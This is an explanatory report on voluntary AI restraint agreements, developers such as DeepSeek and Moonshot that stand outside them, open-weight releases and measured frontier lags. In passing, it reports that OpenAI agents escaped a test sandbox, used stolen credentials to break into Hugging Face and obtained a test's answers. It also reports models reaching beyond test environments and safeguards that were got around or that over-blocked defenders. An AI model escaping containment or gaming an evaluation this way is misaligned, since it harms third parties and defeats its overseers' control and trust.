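# AI Restraint Agreements and the Developers Outside Them: Rival Breakthroughs and Open-Weight Releases

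## What is an AI restraint regime, and who stands outside it today?

An AI restraint regime is a set of promises or rules, voluntary or binding, by which AI developers or states limit what they build or release, or how fast they do it. Three voluntary regimes among companies now cover most of the world's leading developers. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that December. Six American companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026.

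These documents apply only to their signatories. A capable developer that never signed can build the system that the others have agreed to hold back, or publish it for anyone to download, without breaking any promise. How much this matters depends on which developers haven't signed and on what the signatories promised, which in some cases is not much.

### Members, outsiders and the frontier

A member of a restraint regime is a company or state that has accepted the regime's obligations. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, became a member of the Seoul regime when it signed in May 2024. An outsider is a company or state that can build advanced AI but has not accepted the obligations. DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is an outsider to Seoul. A company can be a member of one regime and an outsider to another, as Zhipu is because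 it signed in Seoul but not at the White House.

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given time. In December 2024 that was OpenAI's o3, which far surpassed earlier results on standard tests. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the reasoning models DeepSeek and another Chinese start-up, Moonshot, released around the same time competed with o1, o3's considerably weaker predecessor. These models were therefore close behind the frontier.

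DeepSeek-R1 is also an example of an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numerical parameters set during training. If the developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet, which it can later revoke.

Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. On the day of the White House Accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that his company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the interview, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Read the deal*. Two months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories had signed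 a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes it as a request to Washington for international tools to slow development deliberately if AI begins to advance beyond human control.

### Staying out is different from cheating

A member of a restraint regime cheats when it fails to do what it promised. For example, the Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework (a document stating which severe risks the company would treat as intolerable and what it would do about them) by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but many did not. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) called compliance patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. This is a serious failure, but there are well-known ways to respond. Critics can compare what a member promised with what it did. Other members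 can demand an explanation, ask for inspections, or suspend their own commitments, and if the regime has the force of law, a court can impose a fine.

None of this applies to a company that never signed. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, so it was not obliged to produce a safety framework. Critics could not accuse it of breaking a commitment, and the signatories could not suspend it. Better verification would not help either, because an inspector could establish exactly what an outsider had trained, on which chips and for how long, and still find no breach. To change an outsider's behaviour, members have to persuade it to join or put pressure on it from outside. If they can't do either, they can only change their own commitments.

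### Who has signed what

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | December 2024 | 29 September 2026 |
| Signatories | 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu; by February 2025 also Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI | 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and 01.AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
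| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; set risk thresholds; hold back any model whose risks stay above them | Keep a safety team; test models before release; protect data and infrastructure; disclose a model's limits | Internal controls; an internal team to check them; an outside auditor; a board committee |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary, with follow-up by a ministry's think tank | Voluntary; "morally binding" in Trump's words |
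| Notable absentees | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent | Moonshot; every company outside China | Microsoft, Amazon; every company outside the United States |

Of the three, only the Seoul text contains a duty to stop. Under its mechanism, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, each company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot do so, it undertakes not to develop or deploy the model at all.

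That is a real limit on what a member may build, but the company decides where the limit lies. The signatories agreed that "trusted actors", such as their home governments, should have some input into the thresholds, but nobody has a veto. The commitments also cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Read literally, they do not apply to a member's best model if it trails the leaders by a year. An outsider that joined while still behind would likewise face no limits on its models until it caught up.

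Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, although the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. In Singer's view, the thin response did not necessarily show a lack of interest. The British government, which had co-hosted the summit with South Korea, added four companies to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the Paris summit opened, which left them very little time to write the frameworks due there.

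The Chinese commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories made six promises, mostly to follow routine practices: a safety team with a named leader, adversarial testing before each release, encryption of operational data, security drills for infrastructure, openness about what a model can and cannot do, and research into newer risks such as those of autonomous agents. There is no binding enforcement, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that the think tank asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the promises, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing.

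A pledge backed by a ministry may matter more than its legal status suggests. Singer points out that an earlier self-discipline pledge from the same alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That precedent is plausible, but it is only one case, and those regulations dealt with consumer products rather than whether a company may train a more powerful model.

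The White House Accord is the newest and shortest of the three, with one page of text and one of signatures. It has four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording about break-ins with recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

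The Accord goes further on outside audit than the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to consider external evaluation only "as appropriate". But it sets no risk thresholds and never requires a company to leave a model untrained or unreleased. It also has no penalties or timeline, as Stan (2026) observed in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The six companies had several of its practices in place before they signed, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They also left open a tougher successor, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

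The Accord's origins help explain its modesty. Stan relays reports from Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta conceived the idea and circulated the draft, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Zuckerberg has distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown. On the morning of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants the industry to slow down, also signed, but told reporters that the document was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

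The lists overlap a good deal. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI appear on both the Seoul and Chinese lists, which together covered 34 companies by February 2025. All six signatories of the Accord were already on the Seoul list, so the Accord brought no new developer under any promise. None of the three documents limits the speed of AI development. As of autumn 2026, no regime yet requires pacing, though individual companies do it by choice and others petition for it.

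### What DeepSeek had and had not promised

DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024, about a month before it released R1, though it is often described as having stood outside all safety commitments at the time. It had not signed in Seoul, and it was not among the four companies that joined the Seoul list in February 2025. Its Chinese signature is easy to miss in English because AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the company under a literal rendering of its name, "Beijing DeepQuest AI". Singer drew attention to the signature within days of R1's success. He thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two were very close and some passages were identical.

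The Chinese pledge most resembles the Seoul one on testing and transparency. It required DeepSeek to test R1 adversarially before release and to tell the public about the model's limitations and risks. It also required "appropriate" safety measures when making a model open, and is more explicit about this than the Seoul text. DeepSeek could decide for itself which measures were appropriate, and it also had to define its own "realistic" baselines for risk.

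The two texts differ on the stopping rule. Signatories of the Chinese pledge name no level of danger at which they would refrain from training or publishing a model, and they have no duty to let an outside auditor look. Concordia AI noted the same gap, and Singer suggests a motive for it. Red lines might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after a crackdown on its technology companies that had left lasting damage. DeepSeek may or may not have tested R1 as thoroughly as it had promised, but publishing the weights of a very capable model, which caused the alarm, was compatible with everything it had signed. A member of a loose regime can do the same things as a developer outside a strict one, so the number of signatures is an unreliable measure of safety.

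In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes that represents China in international discussions of AI safety, issued an expanded version of the pledge. It added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and strengthened the language on preventing misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but still set no thresholds. AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round, but that is weak evidence of a retreat. The full text, in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), names the association's members as the initiators and lists no signatory companies, and the accompanying announcement describes putting the new version into practice with the companies that had already signed.

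### Three kinds of outsider

Companies end up outside a regime for different reasons, and the reason matters for what members can do about it.

Some outsiders are the laboratories of a rival state. The clearest case is Moonshot, which went on to build Kimi K3 in 2026. It is missing from the Seoul list, the first seventeen signatories of the Chinese pledge and the White House Accord. American or British lawmakers cannot simply order such a company to comply, so restraining it depends on diplomacy with its own government, which can. The prospects for that diplomacy were mixed in September 2026. The United States and China had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump told reporters on the day of the Accord that he had not really wanted to do anything with China, since America was leading.

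Others are domestic companies that decline to sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed the Accord, but neither company has signed it. A government can deal with such outsiders much more easily because it can legislate. If Congress wrote the four layers into law, they would bind these companies whether or not they had signed. Whether a company has signed is also a poor guide to its views on restraint. Microsoft and Amazon had both accepted the stricter Seoul terms two years earlier. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported that Nadella had supported deliberate pacing in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Zuckerberg, who wrote the Accord, does not favour a slowdown.

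Another kind of outsider is the newcomer whom nobody thought to invite. Organisers invite the companies they know, so their lists go out of date as soon as an unexpected company does well. Singer described DeepSeek as "previously little-known" in the week after R1 made it famous, eight months after the Seoul summit. A newcomer may have no objection to a regime and may even want to follow its rules, but it cannot always find out what they are. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this, and that critics saw a risk of Washington quietly deciding who gets a head start.

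A company can fit more than one of these descriptions. In May 2024, DeepSeek was both foreign to most of the Seoul signatories and obscure. The labels also depend on the observer's country, since from Beijing, Microsoft and Google look like a rival state's laboratories.

A developer outside a regime, whatever its reason for being there, can put the regime under strain in two ways. First, it can move ahead of the members. They have then held back a capability that exists anyway, at a company that accepts none of their precautions, and every further month of restraint widens the gap. The danger in this case depends on how the outsider's best model compares with the members' best. Second, it can openly release a capable model, even one some way behind the frontier. Anyone can then download abilities that the members had kept behind their own controls, and no later agreement can recall the copies.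 The danger here depends on whether the model is capable enough for someone who downloads it to do serious harm, and hardly at all on how it compares with the members' models. Members can release models openly too, and several want to keep the option. Microsoft organised an open letter in defence of open-weight models in July 2026, and Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI were among the signatories, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development*.

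## What happened when DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 came from outside?

Chinese start-ups released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, and both models came closer to the American frontier than most observers had expected. Opponents of AI regulation concluded both times that a country that restrains its own developers will lose to one that doesn't. If they are right, each release should make restraint harder to sustain. Yet twelve days after Kimi K3's release, more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government for the means to slow AI development.

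### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek published its weights, but most of the surprise concerned its cost and its origin. It had reportedly cost $6 million, yet it seemed to match models on which American companies had spent billions. Investors worried that companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little computing power, and on 27 January they sold technology shares heavily, though Fortune (2025) quoted one analyst who thought it a good moment to buy Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, according to Xie's *How China's Kimi K3 shocks US AI industry*. The fear about chips proved wrong, and the largest technology companies went on to raise their AI spending. That spending could pass $1 trillion cumulatively in 2027, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in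 Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the public had misread the release. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, he said the cost of reaching a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and that R1 fit that trend. The new development, in his view, was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier. He considered the open weights "mostly" a red herring, because almost everything he had written about R1 would have applied to a closed model of the same strength.

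The interview also shows how R1 entered the argument about regulation. Opponents of American AI bills had been saying for about a year that "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead". Amodei called this "absolutely correct", but concluded that the United States should widen its lead through export controls on chips, then use part of that lead to work on safety. He reasoned that a country two years ahead could take six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead, while a country level with its rival would have no time to spare.

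He therefore thought that R1 made export controls more important. DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips, few enough to smuggle, but controls could still stop a Chinese company from acquiring a million. He also recommended banning sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip unsuited to training models but good at running them. He was sceptical about an agreement with Beijing. He said that only very convincing evidence of danger would make two rival powers pause, and that people who wanted a pause should first produce that evidence.

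### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot, a Beijing company founded in 2023, announced Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. Customers could use it online immediately, and the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4, from April, has 1.6 trillion.

Kimi K3's results were strong, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says the model's overall performance "still trails" the two leading American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some press coverage overstated the results. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported as a general claim that K3 had "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but Moonshot had used those words about a single test, in which models wrote fast code for graphics chips.

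K3's most striking independent result came from Arena, a company that asks people to compare the output of unnamed models. Developers using Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and finished ahead of the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported these scores on launch day and warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliable the model was in ordinary work.

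K3 was also cheaper than its American rivals, although not cheap by Chinese standards. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word), compared with $50 for Fable 5 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4. Max Weinbach, an analyst whom Ji and Pedone interviewed, considered the reaction overblown. He thought that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was better and cheaper, and that K3 was so large that running it well required racks of Nvidia hardware costing $4 million to $6 million each.

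The timing caused more alarm than any single score. Gordon (2026) recalls in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. As recently as April, the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by declaring the commanding American lead "gone", a stronger claim than Moonshot made for its own model.

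On Friday 17 July, the Nasdaq closed down 1.4% and the S&P 500 down 1%, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost 7%, though it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, whose shares many investors treat as a proxy for OpenAI, lost 9%. Nvidia's market value fell by just over $100 billion, about a sixth of its loss after R1. But investors had already been selling chip shares before K3 appeared. Gordon also reported a much steeper fall, of almost 30%, for Zhipu, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot that now calls itself Z.ai, so some investors were evidently judging which Chinese start-up would win rather than whether America would lose.

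So many people wanted to use K3 that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July. It published the weights on 27 July, as promised. The files came to 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

### How people used K3 in the argument over regulation

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded within a day. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race." Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* suggested that Sacks was answering that proposal.

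Sacks's argument is a weak explanation of how Moonshot caught up. Anthropic's proposal was not law, and the administration had begun to restrict American releases only that summer. Moonshot closed most of the gap while American companies were building new models about as fast as they could. The argument works better as a warning about the future. If the lead is only a few months, a slow approval process could use it up.

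Others blamed safety limits that already existed. In June the government had temporarily imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the more powerful model behind it, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Days later Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2, saying that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". *Kimi K3凭什么让马斯克点赞，让硅谷“破防”？* (沈, 2026), an article in the Chinese press, gives a more practical example from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When intruders broke into the site, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed American models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from hackers and blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

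Safeguards may have lowered the American scores in Moonshot's comparisons. In one of Moonshot's in-house coding tests, 10% of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filter. All this is fair evidence that restrictions can lead users to choose an outsider's model. It does not show that the restrictions slowed American research, because they governed who could use a finished model and for what, while the laboratories kept training new ones.

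Officials who wanted tighter controls on China took K3 as support for their case. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, or training K3 on Fable's outputs. In a post that appears in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between routes into American models to avoid detection. The administration and the companies behind that month's industry letter continued to defend open-weight models in general. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that developers in both countries commonly practise distillation.

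The dispute matters for restraint as well as for intellectual property. An outsider that relies heavily on distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it should slow down if the members do, whereas one with its own research strength can keep going without them. In the Brookings Institution explainer *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, Chan (2026) leans towards the second view of Moonshot. He regards distillation as a real problem but thinks the gap between K3 and the best American models is too narrow for distillation alone to explain. That seems likely, but it doesn't establish how much slower Moonshot would have been without Fable.

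Musk's response looked most like a race. His company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had signed the Seoul commitments, so a signatory was reacting to an outsider. He called K3 "impressive" and announced that the next version of his Grok model would soon surpass it. Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, replied, "Let's wait and see," according to Zhang's *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim* (2026). On 28 July Musk said Grok 4.6 would come out around 7 August and the larger Grok 4.7 a few weeks later, according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*. Grok 4.6 came out by mid-August. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that it scored about level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Fable 5 on a widely used index.

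But Musk had set this pace before he saw K3. On 28 June he announced that SpaceX would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. K3 gave him a rival to name and perhaps a reason to hurry, but it is unlikely to have been the reason for the programme. Both companies also had investors to impress. Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, was SpaceX's first model since going public, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted, and Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong.

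### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, the day after Moonshot published the weights, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers released a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Their one request was that the US government support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

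The list had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy akrolsmir posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It passed 1,200 on 29 July. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) put the total at 1,273 on 30 July. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

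The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one, supported by a third party. They went to a government because of the outsider problem. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not mention K3, though it had provided an example of that pressure in the previous two weeks.

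Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traced the demand for a slowdown to events inside the American laboratories, and mentioned Chinese open-weight models only among the obstacles to one. In April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and revealed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its own agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

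### Did K3 make restraint harder?

Support for restraint became louder in July 2026 after K3, and it came from people whose employers stood to lose most from Moonshot's success. This does not fit the claim that an outsider's success destroys support for restraint. However, K3 may have weakened the case for slowing down while the Hugging Face break-in strengthened it by more. The two became public five days apart, so the dates cannot separate their effects.

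Most of what followed K3 had begun earlier, and people used K3 as new evidence for positions they already held. The administration was already closing a gap in its chip controls by 2 June, when the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) welcomed its decision to block sales to Chinese companies based outside mainland China. Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* reported an April memo in which the White House accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Sacks had opposed regulation for years. The loosening of American safety limits also came too early for K3 to have caused it, since Fable 5 was back on general sale by the day Moonshot made its announcement.

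Some things did change. Investors sold shares, Kratsios named a specific company and model, and American officials threatened investigations and sanctions but had not yet acted on those threats. Moonshot cannot undo its publication of the weights, but it had announced that it would publish them on the first day, before anyone in Washington reacted.

The clearest act of restraint in this period had no visible connection to K3. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The company also deactivated the research model involved, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. OpenAI did this in the same few weeks that a Chinese competitor almost caught up with it. A serious accident can evidently outweigh competitive pressure for a while, at least inside the company that caused it.

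"Pacing the Frontier", by contrast, was a request and did not commit the signatories' employers to anything. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were still urging the laboratories to set up a pacing framework among themselves. The White House Accord later that month contained no such framework.

No pacing agreement existed when R1 and K3 were released, so they provide little evidence of how a real one would hold up against an outsider. They are also unrepresentative, because both became famous for the alarm they caused. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, offered near-frontier performance at a very low price but unsettled the markets much less. A fair test would have to include quieter releases like that one.

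Still, a shrinking American lead could explain why Amodei changed his position, since a company only a few months ahead would risk losing its lead by slowing down alone. In early 2025 he wanted to build a long American lead and use some of it for safety, and he doubted that Washington and Beijing could agree on much. By July 2026 he had signed a request for an international effort. K3 can at most have reinforced a change already under way, because Anthropic had called for a coordinated mechanism six weeks before K3 appeared, citing the prospect of AI that builds its own successors.

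## How much delay can the leading developers buy without the outsiders?

If the leading developers slow down alone, they can delay dangerous capabilities by about the length of their lead. They can delay them longer only if their slowdown also slows the outsiders. The lead is the number of months of progress between their best model and the outsiders' best model. In mid-2026 most estimates put it between three and eight months, far less than the two-year lead in Dario Amodei's example from early 2025.

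The members in this calculation are the large American developers, since they are the companies now discussing pacing. The outsiders are mostly Chinese developers of open-weight models. Zhipu counts as an outsider because its signature at Seoul would not bind it to an agreement among American companies.

### How testers measure the lead

Most testers look for an older American model that performs about as well as the outsider's new one, then count the months between the two releases. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this in April for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It ran the model on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a technique from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability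 θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability matches difficulty. V4 Pro's capability was roughly equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI repeated the exercise for Zhipu's newest model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Overall, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to an OpenAI model from six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

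Britain's AI Security Institute tests cybersecurity in more depth. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it gave models 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven on the long exercise. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

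The two institutes examined Kimi K3 together a week after its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but K3 was clearly behind. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the simulated network had no active defenders.

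Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Its more recent figures, on the page *Open-weight models*, are higher but cover narrower skills. They include a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, and one of about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

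Nathan Lambert (2026), who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, thought the gap had shrunk after K3 from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five (*The open-weights escalation*). In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. The lowest figure, a couple of weeks, appeared in the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

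| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and cybersecurity | About 6 and 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
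| Lambert | July 2026 | Kimi K3, general judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3, general judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek lags depend most on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, partly because it used tests that DeepSeek could not have seen. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public test of graduate-level science, the same three models scored 90%, 91% and 96%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, similarly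 found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to broad ability. The experience of Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis is consistent with this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they had chosen, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

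The estimated gap also depends on the statistical rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day, Epoch's analysts take the best open-weight model available and find the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculate them many times from random samples of the results, and count the open model as caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they required it to have the higher central score, the average gap would be six months instead of four.

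Estimates also depend on which models they compare. Epoch's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* reports an average lag since 2023. Epoch's estimate of the gap between open and closed models over almost the same period was only three months. One reason for the difference is that the best open model was sometimes American, as Meta's Llama 3.1 was in mid-2024. The gap between countries is more relevant to a slowdown among American companies.

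All these methods measure how old a matched American model is, and an outsider may need longer than that to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. If leaders have just made an unusually large advance, the next few months of catching up will be harder than the last few, or as Mowshowitz puts it, "the months are denser now". UK AISI warns that its own estimate, which found that open models had matched the closed models of February, was no sign that they would soon match the much larger jumps of April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

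In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. That estimate now looks more accurate than it first did, since Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months falls within his range. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented K3's release, ten weeks after his remark, as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink, but K3 was weakest at the cyber capabilities he was describing.

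The gap also changes over time. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and then 4.8 to 6 months to match the first strong agentic models, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Cloutier and colleagues see the catch-up time halving with each cycle, but there have been only three cycles. More recently, the gap may have begun to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as the United States tightened chip controls and cracked down on distillation.

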